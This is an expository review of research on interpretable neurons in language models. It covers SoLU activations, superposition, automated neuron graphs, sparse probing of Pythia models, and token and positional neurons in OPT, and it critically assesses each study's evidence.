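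*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) proposed the same combination of SoLU and LayerNorm for small image models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SoLU has remained uncommon in language models and describes this as a limitation of the neuron graphs built from SoLU models.

### The blinded test

To measure interpretability, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), 600 neurons in total. Three of the researchers evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one to two minutes looking for a common theme in text snippets on which it fired strongly, with the activations highlighted. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained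 at least 80 percent of the strongest firings.

| Models | Neurons rated per type | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | 240 | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% |

The difference for models of up to 40 layers is probably real. It was about the same at all four model sizes, and with 240 neurons in each group, a gap of 25 points is very unlikely to occur by chance.

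The result for the 64-layer model is much less clear. The two percentages correspond to 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. This isn't enough to establish the group's claim that SoLU still improves interpretability somewhat at 50 billion parameters.

"Softmax Linear Units" suggests two possible explanations for SoLU's weaker effect in the 64-layer model. Neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator is less likely to recognize in two minutes. This would fit the researchers' impression of the 64-layer model, but one would then expect the ordinary 64-layer model to score lower than smaller ordinary models, and it scored about the same. Alternatively, something about deep models or their training might weaken SoLU's effect. No experiment distinguishes the two explanations.

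The extra LayerNorm may also account for part of the gain. The group trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function, and rated 60 of its neurons. The share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the ordinary model's and the SoLU model's. With a sample this small, the true share could be close to either, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from SoLU itself.

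The evaluators also differed in how strict they were. Two of them marked about 40 percent of the ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the third marked only about 20 percent. All three marked about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons. When the group discussed this after unblinding the data, the third evaluator seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. The effect might therefore be larger under a stricter standard, but the group hesitates to conclude this from one person's ratings.

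Like the 2020 study of keys by Geva and colleagues, the test did not include random directions, but the evaluators did judge neurons from an ordinary model under the same conditions for comparison. Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that a list of top examples can look coherent just because a model gives similar texts similar vectors. That would probably inflate both models' scores, so it doesn't readily explain why one scored so much higher.

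The test is less informative about whether neurons represent meanings. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples of a suitable rule, so token neurons and concept neurons counted equally. The group found both kinds when exploring the models informally, but the increase from 35 to 60 percent could consist mostly of token neurons.

About a third of the neurons in ordinary models passed, a result that deserves more attention than it got because the group had found such models very hard to understand. Two minutes with the top examples may be too lenient a test, or ordinary neurons may be easier to interpret than the group had thought. The group also acknowledges that its models differed from GPT-3 in several ways, including longer contexts and more text from books, and that other choices of architecture might have made neurons interpretable without SoLU.

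### What the small activations contain

If LayerNorm brings suppressed features back, a neuron that seems interpretable before LayerNorm should seem less so after it. Elhage and colleagues tested this by examining texts from across a neuron's activation range, not just those that activated it most strongly. For many seemingly interpretable neurons, they found far more texts that didn't fit the neuron's apparent meaning when they measured activations after LayerNorm, especially among weak activations.

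One author then made a rough count for a single neuron, which responded to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted around a thousand examples, from before and after LayerNorm, by whether they fit this description. At low activations, the examples from after LayerNorm were much more likely not to fit it. He knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, which could have biased his sorting. The group thought the effect was too striking for bias to explain, but nobody repeated the count blind.

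They hypothesize that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features in the upper tier have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Features in the lower tier are spread in small amounts over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is active. This matches the arithmetic above, in which the spread-out vector vanished next to an input of 4 but had full strength on its own.

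If this is right, SoLU makes some features easier to find and others harder. The group suspects that the hidden features are essential to the model's performance and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. A researcher who looked only at the values before LayerNorm could easily miss them and wrongly believe they had understood the whole layer. The writer Gwern, quoted in the post *Interpretability isn't free*, considers this extremely concerning for safety, arguing that a model that merely looks interpretable is more dangerous than one that obviously isn't. The group still preferred SoLU because they now understood many more features than before.

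Later summaries differ slightly on where the polysemanticity went. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) says SoLU pushed it into other neurons and into LayerNorm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says it went into secondary neurons, whose activations the softmax suppresses and LayerNorm can amplify again, and takes this as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of a single layer. But the "left" and "right" neuron shows that a neuron can also have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several unrelated ones when it fires weakly.

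Whether such a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on the definition. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, says he would probably use the word for a neuron that fires very strongly for one feature and a bit for many others. By his standard, SoLU may well have produced many monosemantic neurons. If the standard includes weak activations, we can't tell from the test, because the evaluators never saw a sample of them. They also saw few counterexamples, because these appeared only when they happened to be in the same snippet as a strong activation. More recent tests can include such cases. For instance, the test in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) checks each description both on texts where the neuron fires and on texts where it is silent.

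Elhage and colleagues later came to a similar view of their own test. They added a warning to the paper that a neuron with one meaning at high activation may not have one meaning overall. This warning applies especially when researchers try to make the large activations monosemantic. They now think that top examples are probably a poor guide for choosing between architectures.

This is a serious problem for the main result, because SoLU affects which activations are large. It leaves a neuron's value almost unchanged when the neuron fires strongly on its own and shrinks it when many others fire too. The strongest examples are therefore likely to be cases where one feature dominates, even if the neuron's weaker activations are as mixed as before. The rise from 35 to 60 percent is good evidence that more neurons in SoLU models have a recognizable strongest response, but weak evidence about the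 rest of what those neurons do.

### Why the recovery counted as evidence for superposition

In 2022 there was little direct evidence that language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues say researchers favored the hypothesis mostly because it was intuitively more compelling than the alternatives. They call their result "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for it.

"Softmax Linear Units" argues that superposition lets a model use more features than it has neurons, so preventing it should hurt performance. SoLU alone did hurt performance. Adding LayerNorm let the model again use features spread over many neurons, and performance recovered. After LayerNorm, neurons activate weakly on unrelated texts, as one would expect if the model was using such features.

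The result also counts against one of the rival explanations listed in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, that the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If that were the whole explanation, there would be enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A model could then in principle line the features up with the neurons without performing worse, so SoLU should have reduced performance little or not at all.

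But SoLU also penalizes features that each have their own neuron when they occur together. If four neurons each receive an input of 1, they could represent one feature spread over all four, or four separate features with one neuron each. SoLU reduces every activation to 0.25 in both cases. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, many neurons normally fired at once. A model with perfectly monosemantic neurons could therefore also perform worse with SoLU, and LayerNorm could help it too.

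The scale of the activations is another possible explanation. SoLU makes activations in a wide layer very small, and LayerNorm was originally meant to fix this. Rescaling the activations by a constant could separate these effects, because it would correct their typical size without making spread-out vectors as large as concentrated ones. The paper reports no such experiment, so the evidence does seem "circumstantial".

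Experiments on toy models give another reason for caution about inferring how much superposition a model has from its performance. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* compares ReLU with SoLU and four other functions in tiny networks that compress a list of numbers, such as ten numbers into five, and then reconstruct it. *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition* extends the comparison to 20 more functions and confirms that SoLU enforces sparsity. It also finds that small changes in the activation function can greatly change the amount of superposition without a corresponding change in the loss. However, these networks are very different from language models, and they apply the activation function to the reconstruction instead of in an MLP layer.

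*Interpretability isn't free* argues that, if the superposition hypothesis is true, a model of fixed size and architecture that benefits from having more concepts than neurons can't give every neuron a single meaning without performing worse. Adding neurons wouldn't solve the problem, because there is no natural limit to how finely a model can usefully divide concepts. The post's author isn't confident in this argument, and mentions that models might still become interpretable without hurting performance if interpretability helped training escape poor solutions.

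The researchers at Anthropic later became more pessimistic. They had initially thought that they could train models without superposition if they accepted a large loss of performance, and that such models would be very useful for research even if nobody deployed them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that they went as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This is the limit of the kind of competition that SoLU introduces, and it rules out superposition completely, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

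They explain this with an example. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest. Its average loss is

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

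If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second solution is better, so training favors a neuron with two meanings. There is no superposition here, because there is only one neuron and so no other to share a feature with. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models, because the usual training objective rewards representing many features ambiguously more than representing a few precisely.

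The example depends on the model having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss would be zero without any mixing. Real language models probably have far more useful features than neurons, so the same pressure to mix features should apply to them.

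## Token neurons and concept neurons by depth in the SoLU models

The blinded test measured how many neurons in each SoLU model looked interpretable. Elhage and colleagues also explored by hand what neurons at different depths responded to. Near the input, they found neurons that put word fragments together. In the middle, they found neurons for more abstract properties of the text, and near the output, neurons that break words back into fragments.

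### A model with one layer

The base64 neuron comes from a one-layer model, so Elhage and colleagues could check their interpretation against its direct effects on the logits. The neuron fires on base64 text and makes the model more likely to predict more base64. They also found neurons in this model for text in capital letters and for a number followed by a comma, as in "12,500".

The base64 neuron is a concept neuron with only one attention layer before it. So a model doesn't need depth to have concept neurons, at least when the concept is recognizable from the surface text, as base64 is from a few odd fragments in a row.

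### Early layers: from fragments to words

The other examples come from models with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. Many neurons in their early layers respond to compound words or to words made of several tokens, like the neuron that fires on "ing" after "Trend". Elhage and colleagues call this step de-tokenization, in which the model turns tokens, whose boundaries are an artifact of the tokenizer, into representations of words and phrases such as "machine learning".

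A neuron at the position of "ing" only receives input from that position, so an attention layer first has to copy information about "Trend" there. Suppose each fragment alone would give the neuron an input of 2, and the two together give 4. Because SoLU is superlinear, the neuron can respond strongly to the whole word and only weakly to either fragment. Its output can then represent a meaning that isn't just the sum of the fragments, which is necessary for a word like "stragglers".

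Other early neurons separate different uses of one token. Elhage and colleagues found three neurons for "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Each fires on the word in its own language but not in the other two or in English, where "die" is a verb. They also found separate neurons for the character "<" in Python code, in IRC chat logs and in HTML or XML. In Python it usually means "less than", in chat logs it often comes before a user's name, and in HTML it opens a tag.

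These neurons fall between token neurons and concept neurons. The German "die" neuron responds to one particular token, but only when the text is in German, which many different words could indicate.

SoLU seems to have helped most in these early layers, where the group had been stuck before.

### Middle layers: people, music and tables

In the middle layers, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that are harder to describe with a list of tokens. One seems to fire on numbers, written as digits or as words, when and only when they count people. They also give "any clause that describes music" as an example of a middle-layer concept.

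The SoLU models process text from left to right, so in "the crash injured twelve passengers" the number neuron has to fire on "twelve" before the model has processed "passengers". It can only use the earlier text, which suggests that people are about to be counted. One could therefore also describe the neuron as predicting that a word for people comes next. The "only when" part of the neuron's description is hard to establish from top-activating examples, which include few counterexamples.

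Some neurons in the middle layers represent neither tokens nor meanings. For example, one seems to help the model keep track of layout, specifically the columns in tables drawn with plain text characters.

Elhage and colleagues also noticed neurons for famous people and for geographic regions, like those that other researchers had described in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They suggest that this training led CLIP's image side to learn features that occur naturally in language.

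### Late layers: from words to fragments

The "st" neuron makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers". A similar neuron fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps the model write "nappies" as "n", "app" and "ies". Elhage and colleagues call this re-tokenization. They compare each such neuron to an extra item in the output vocabulary that is available only when the preceding tokens meet certain conditions.

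It is less certain that these neurons spell out a word the model has already chosen. A neuron that promotes "app" simply because it sometimes follows "n" could have the same direct logit effects. To tell the difference, one could compare the neuron's activation on "n" in a passage about babies with its activation on "n" where "nappies" would make no sense. The model could predict the last fragment, "ies", largely from the preceding fragments, because few words start with "napp".

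### One word through all three stages

The following example illustrates how the stages could fit together, but no one traced this circuit in a SoLU model. Suppose the model reads "At dusk the stragglers reached the camp. The cook had kept some soup for the" and then continues with "stragglers".

1. The word arrives as "st", "rag" and "glers". Attention copies information about the first two fragments to the position of "glers", where an early neuron fires on the combination and writes a direction that stands for the whole word.
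2. Neurons in the middle layers respond to what the word means here, such as a group of people who have fallen behind. Attention carries some of this to the final "the", where the model favors "stragglers" as the next word.
3. The vocabulary has no single token for "stragglers", so the model outputs "st". The next position starts from the embedding of "st" alone, and attention has to supply the information that the word in progress is "stragglers". A late neuron then fires and raises "rag". At the position after that, another neuron raises "glers".

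Of these neurons, Elhage and colleagues report only the one that makes "rag" more likely after "st". A model could also continue the word correctly without using its meaning, because "stragglers" already appears in the passage and attention could copy its fragments one at a time.

### Splitting, families and the mirror image

Elhage and colleagues describe several wider patterns, including one they call neuron splitting, but they investigated none of them in detail. In neuron splitting, a larger model has several specific neurons where a smaller model has a general one. One small model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in a hexadecimal number. Another neuron fired on German uses of tokens that also occur in English, and in a larger model it seemed to split into neurons for single tokens, such as German "die".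 No neuron literally divides, because the researchers trained the models separately and compared them afterward.

Splitting makes it harder to say whether larger models have more concept neurons. The hexadecimal neuron responds to hexadecimal text regardless of its characters, while the neurons it splits into each respond to one character in such text. A larger model can therefore have neurons that look more like token neurons because it makes finer distinctions. Yet the researchers had the impression that neurons in their largest model represented more sophisticated concepts.

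The "die" neurons also belong to what the researchers call a family, a significant number of early neurons that fit the description "token X in language Y" for different values of X and Y. If the pattern held for 100 tokens in five languages, one description would cover 500 neurons. In vision models, neurons that detect the same shape at different angles form similar families, and Elhage and colleagues say that recognizing these families can make circuits up to 50 times simpler to understand. They suggest that languages might play a similar role to angles.

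Late layers also seem to reverse what early layers do, since early neurons recognize words made of several tokens and late neurons turn such words back into tokens. One would expect something like this in any model that reads and writes word fragments but performs better when it works with whole words in between.

### How far the examples can be trusted

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the examples by hand and did not try to be systematic or to compare these neurons with those of ordinary models. They say only that they could not find most of these kinds of neurons before they trained SoLU models. This doesn't show that ordinary models lack such neurons, and the next section covers direct searches for them.

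They also aren't very confident in their interpretations of most neurons. They studied most of the SoLU neurons far less thoroughly than a group they mention for comparison, which published two papers with seven lines of evidence on a handful of neurons for curves in a vision model.

The evidence for the pattern by depth is weaker than the evidence for the individual examples. Nobody sorted a random sample of neurons from each layer into token neurons and concept neurons, so the examples show that each kind exists at a certain depth but not how common it is there. A researcher who expects early neurons to respond to words may also find such neurons more easily.

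### Turning neurons into token graphs

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) took a more systematic approach in *N2G*, using a program that describes neurons automatically. They tested it on 50 random neurons per layer of a six-layer SoLU model, and *Neuron to Graph* extends the test to all 18,432 MLP neurons in the model. For each neuron, the program takes the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, each 1,024 tokens long. It builds a graph from ten of them and tests the graph on the other ten.

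1. Pruning: the program finds the token with the highest activation and removes everything before it. It then restores the preceding tokens one by one until the activation is at least half of what it was.
2. Importance: it masks each remaining token in turn. If this lowers the activation from 4 to 1, the token's importance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, which was the threshold for keeping a token in the first version.
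3. Variation: DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, suggests replacements for the important tokens. The program keeps a replacement if the neuron's activation stays above half of its value on the pruned text.
4. Assembly: it combines the sequences into a graph in which each path ends at a token that activates the neuron. Unimportant tokens become blanks that match anything.

One graph describes a neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) that fires on "except" after words such as "everyone". To predict activations on a new text, the program checks whether each token and the tokens before it match a path in the graph. The researchers counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum in the training data. They compared the graphs with a simple lookup, which predicts that a neuron will fire on any token that made it fire in the ten training texts, whatever the context.

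| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 | Lookup: precision | Lookup: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two. (The researchers computed F1 for each neuron before averaging, so it doesn't follow from the averages in the table.)

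The graphs work fairly well in the first two layers and get much worse with depth. Foote and colleagues suggest, in line with the SoLU paper, that early neurons respond to a few tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones respond to more abstract concepts that many tokens can express. They contrast a simple graph from layer 0 with a more intricate one for a layer 3 neuron that responds to text about software licenses.

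I don't think the scores alone show this. The graphs match exact tokens, so they will miss a concept neuron whenever it fires on words the program never tried. But they will also do badly on neurons that have several unrelated meanings or depend on distant text.

With depth, the lookup's recall falls only from 0.89 to 0.81, so even in the last layer, neurons mostly fire on tokens that had already activated them in the training texts. Its precision falls by more than half, so in later layers, a token that activated a neuron in those texts more often fails to activate it again. Later neurons seem to differ from early ones mainly in how much they depend on context, and less in how many different tokens they fire on. Common words and punctuation could account for some of the high recall, though, since they appear in almost any text.

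*Neuron to Graph* provides separate evidence that neurons in later layers need much longer contexts, by measuring how much removing earlier tokens reduces activation, averaged over 100 neurons per layer. One neuron in layer 4 depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on the fragment "idae", which ends the scientific names of animal families such as Gekkonidae. The fragment can occur at varying distances from the token that activates the neuron.

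The scores don't show a clear return to tokens in the last layer, where one might expect retokenization. The graphs' F1 stays about the same, although recall rises from 0.16 to 0.26 for a stricter lookup that also requires the five preceding tokens to match. But if the "st" neuron really spells "stragglers", it depends on one token and on a meaning that the earlier text could express in many ways, and a token graph would handle such a neuron badly too.

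A search of the graphs also found a neuron that fires on many unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence, so it responds to a relation between tokens. The search also found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs shared more than 90 percent of their tokens. One pair, in layers 1 and 4, had identical graphs, so a neuron's depth doesn't always determine what it responds to. *Neuron to Graph* suggests that such pairs may result from superposition or from dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training and so encourages redundancy.

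Another neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, one each for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and the English phrase "a fun, over the top". So a SoLU neuron can be polysemantic even in its strongest activations.

The tests used only texts from each neuron's top 20, so the scores don't measure how often the graphs would wrongly predict activation on ordinary text, or how well they describe weak activations. Foote and colleagues say the method also applies to models with the usual activation functions, though they expected the graphs to capture less of what those neurons do. *Understanding Large Language Models* is mistaken in saying that the method works only on SoLU models.

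## Looking for the same neurons in ordinary models, 2023

Elhage and colleagues picked their examples by hand from models they had built to be readable, so they couldn't say how common such neurons are elsewhere. Two groups then searched families of openly available models with standard activation functions. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose properties of text and looked for neurons that track them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which tokens make each neuron fire.

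### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons carry it. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to at most k neurons.

1. Collect passages labeled as French or not, and record the activation of every neuron in one layer. Because the property belongs to a whole passage, average each neuron's activation over the passage.
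2. Keep the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differs most between French and other passages.
3. Fit a linear classifier to these neurons, keep those with the largest weights, and fit it again. Repeat this until k has fallen from 256 to 1.
4. Score the classifier for each k on new passages, using F1.

If F1 is high at k = 1, a single neuron tracks the property. If F1 rises with k, the property may be in superposition, or it may combine simpler properties. For example, a probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons because the model has one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

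The group probed seven Pythia models for more than 100 properties in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages, LaTeX notation and facts about people. The models have GeLU neurons and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons). In the best layer for each model and property, single neurons reached an average F1 of about 0.83, and sets of eight about 0.90. Randomly chosen neurons reached 0.57 individually and 0.76 in sets of eight, so a probe with several neurons can score fairly well even if none of them specializes in the property.

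The result also depends on the negative examples. If a dataset for politicians contrasts their names with random words, the probe may pick a neuron that responds to people in general. If it contrasts them only with other people's names, the probe may pick a neuron that responds to anything political.

### Word pairs in the early layers

The SoLU examples suggested that early neurons join tokens into words and phrases. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 21 word pairs that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they collected 2,000 snippets ending in the pair, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first word, and 4,000 in which a different word preceded the second.

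For every pair, many individual neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from these near misses. But on ordinary text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron represented a German word.

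A set of such neurons can still identify a phrase reliably. The group found three neurons in one layer that fire on "social security" and respond little to "social" and "security" in other word pairs. Each also fires on other text, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence in the data. The following made-up numbers show how this can work.

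| Text ends in | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| social media | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| national security | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| credit card | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

None of the three neurons responds most strongly to "social security", but the sum of their outputs is highest for that phrase because each neuron mistakenly responds to different phrases. A neuron in a later layer can add the three outputs and a bias (a constant) of −7.5, so that its input is positive only for "social security".

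This lets a layer represent far more word pairs than it has neurons. Ten neurons form 120 different sets of three. Suppose each of 120 word pairs activates its own set, and every activation equals 1. Each neuron then fires on 36 unrelated pairs, so it looks polysemantic. But any two sets share at most two neurons, so a threshold of 2.5 on the sum of a set's activations identifies its pair without error.

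The scheme works because a text can end in only one word pair at a time. If two pairs could occur at once, one activating neurons 1, 2 and 4 and the other activating 3, 5 and 6, the pair assigned to neurons 1, 2 and 3 would seem to be present too. Gurnee and colleagues argue that word sequences suit superposition for this reason.

They also found signs of superposition in the weights. In their small theoretical model, n mutually exclusive features are spaced evenly around a circle, and a ReLU layer must output 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest. Adding features requires larger weights and more negative biases. With five features, each weight vector has length 1.20 and the bias is −0.45. With ten, the length is 2.29 and the bias is −4.24. In the Pythia models, large input weights with strongly negative biases were most common in the early layers. They infer that the first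 quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest, but acknowledge that something else could have caused this pattern.

The study also compared single neurons with random combinations of neurons, which Geva and colleagues had not done in 2020. In early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, single neurons predicted the word pairs better. So these neurons are special directions to some extent, even though they are polysemantic.

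A weaker preference of this kind also seems to exist outside the MLP layers. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched single coordinates of the hidden states of different models, including recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27, which fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but appeared in every pair of models they compared. The argument that the residual stream has no privileged basis may therefore be only approximately right for trained models.

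### Middle-layer neurons for French, Go and patents

A property like being in French lasts for a whole passage and can coincide with almost any topic. If its neuron also stood for other things, the model would often confuse them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected such properties to have their own neurons, which they call context neurons, and found them mostly in the middle layers. Examples include neurons for French text, for code in the programming language Go, and for patent documents. The Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same word.

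To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers fixed one neuron's activation at zero and measured the model's loss on different kinds of text. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised the loss on French passages by 8 percent on average and left the loss on other text nearly unchanged. In the largest model, removing a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. Larger models may have more neurons with similar functions, so that removing one has less effect.

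These are concept neurons by the definitions used here, and the switching-off test provides stronger evidence for them than there is for most of the SoLU examples. The French neuron's concept isn't exactly "French text", because the neuron also fires on French names in passages in other languages. Many of the code neurons don't fire on code comments, which are usually in plain English. The group doesn't claim to have proved that the neurons are monosemantic, because that would require ruling out rare triggers in billions of tokens of text.

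High scores for some of their other neurons were misleading. One neuron predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations on the full text. Nearly all the rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random words that the negative examples hardly included them. Another neuron seemed to identify ice hockey players, but when the researchers averaged its activation for each token in the vocabulary, it looked more like a neuron for Canada.

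A probe also can't show whether the model uses a neuron. The group found single neurons that predicted a person's gender and occupation and whether the person was alive, but removing them hardly affected the model's answers to questions about these facts.

They reported two kinds of property that no small set of neurons tracked well. One was prefixes and suffixes, which a token's embedding may already encode. The other was falsehood, for which a probe needed about 1,000 neurons to reach 90 percent accuracy. They suspected that even this probe detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

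### What changed with model size

On average, larger models represented the properties with fewer neurons, but this trend varied widely by property. Probes with few neurons improved with model size for programming languages and facts about people, but changed little for parts of speech and word pairs. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models did best.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects on how well single neurons score in probes. Larger models learn rarer properties, so a fact about people may get its own neuron only once the model is big enough. But larger models also split broad properties into narrower ones, as Elhage and colleagues had noticed in SoLU models. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and all-caps shouting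 online. A single-neuron probe for capitals then scores worse, although each of the new neurons may be just as easy to understand, so probe scores don't measure how readable a model is.

### Neurons that never fire

Voita and colleagues studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron fires whenever its activation is above zero. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, code, mathematics problems and court opinions.

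Many neurons, all in the first half of the network, never fired. These dead neurons made up more than 70 percent of some layers in the 66-billion-parameter model. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

The researchers explain this by the number of things each layer has to represent. Early layers represent words and short phrases, which are relatively few, so a large model can have dedicated neurons for some of them and still have neurons left over. Later layers represent finer meanings, which far outnumber the neurons. Some dead neurons might also respond to patterns too rare to appear in the 20 million tokens.

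The 350-million-parameter model was the exception. It had no dead neurons, and few of its neurons had a short list of triggers. This may be because it applies LayerNorm after each block, unlike the other OPT models. As with SoLU, a small change in the architecture seems to have had a large effect on the neurons.

### Neurons that detect tokens

In the first half of each model, Voita and colleagues then looked for neurons that fire on a particular token whatever comes before it. They used about 5 million tokens of text and three conditions:

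1. One to five tokens account for at least 95 percent of the neuron's firings.
2. Among these, only tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95 percent of the time count as detected.
3. The detected tokens together still account for at least 95 percent of the firings.

A neuron that fires on nearly every occurrence of "weather" and on hardly anything else passes the test. The neuron for German "die" that Elhage and colleagues described would probably fail in a model also trained on English and Dutch, because it doesn't fire on most other uses of the token. The test therefore finds only the simplest token neurons.

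The largest model had 5,351 of these neurons, a small fraction of its total, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Most detect several spellings or forms of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". One fires on "he", "him" and "himself", which share a meaning as well as some letters, so even these neurons don't always match how the tokenizer divides text.

No layer of this model detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000, because each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below it had not. The researchers compare this to a group of models that each handle part of the work.

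They also looked for neurons that detect sequences of three tokens, using the same 95 percent thresholds but allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models again had more of these detectors, and the number of sequences covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

The output weights of the token detectors suggest why a model would detect a token that is already in the residual stream. The "weather" neuron raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80 percent of the token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected by chance. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current token from the stream as it builds its prediction of the next one.

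That is a plausible reading, but it rests on the weights alone. The researchers didn't switch the detectors off to see whether the current token stayed in the stream longer. A neuron might also lower the score of "weather" because the word rarely occurs twice in a row.

### Neurons that track position

Some neurons in the OPT models depend on where a token stands in the text, regardless of what it is. To find them, Voita and colleagues ran texts of 2,048 tokens through the models. For each neuron, they compared f_p, the share of texts in which it fired at position p, with f, its share over all positions:

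I = (1/2048) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

This is the mutual information between firing and position, which is zero if position makes no difference. A neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second has f = ½, so every term equals log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers called a neuron positional if its score exceeded 0.05. A neuron that fires on 34 percent of tokens in one half and 66 percent in the other would score just above this threshold, so not all of these neurons depend mainly on position.

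The clearest positional neurons switch on and off at regular intervals. The second layer of the smallest model has ten of them, with intervals shifted so that together they cover every position and none is redundant. Neurons like these are the most common positional type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Their positional neurons follow less precise patterns, such as never firing beyond a certain position.

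The researchers also trained two small models, one with an explicit signal for each token's position and one without. Both developed positional neurons, but only the model with the signal developed the regularly alternating kind, which appeared late in training.

Strong positional neurons are neither token neurons nor concept neurons. They also don't fit Geva and colleagues' account of MLP layers as memories, because they don't respond to patterns in the text and their outputs don't seem to favor any meaningful set of tokens.

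### How the two studies fit the pattern by depth

The SoLU examples suggested that models assemble words in early layers, represent more abstract properties in the middle and spell words out near the end. The 2023 studies support the first two steps in ordinary models, where they found word-pair neurons and token detectors in early layers and context neurons mostly in the middle.

Neither study tested the last step. Voita and colleagues counted token triggers only in the lower half of each model, and Gurnee and colleagues probed for properties of text the model had already read. They point out that the last step would be hard to test, because a neuron that seems to continue a word may only recognize how the word begins. The role of the SoLU neuron for "nappies" is uncertain for the same reason.

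The studies seem to contradict each other about the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the most superposition there, while Voita and colleagues found spare neurons and neurons dedicated to single words. They may disagree partly because they looked for different things. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but vastly more possible word pairs, so a model could give some tokens their own neurons and still have to share neurons among pairs. The models also differed in size, with the largest OPT model nearly ten times as large as the largest Pythia model.

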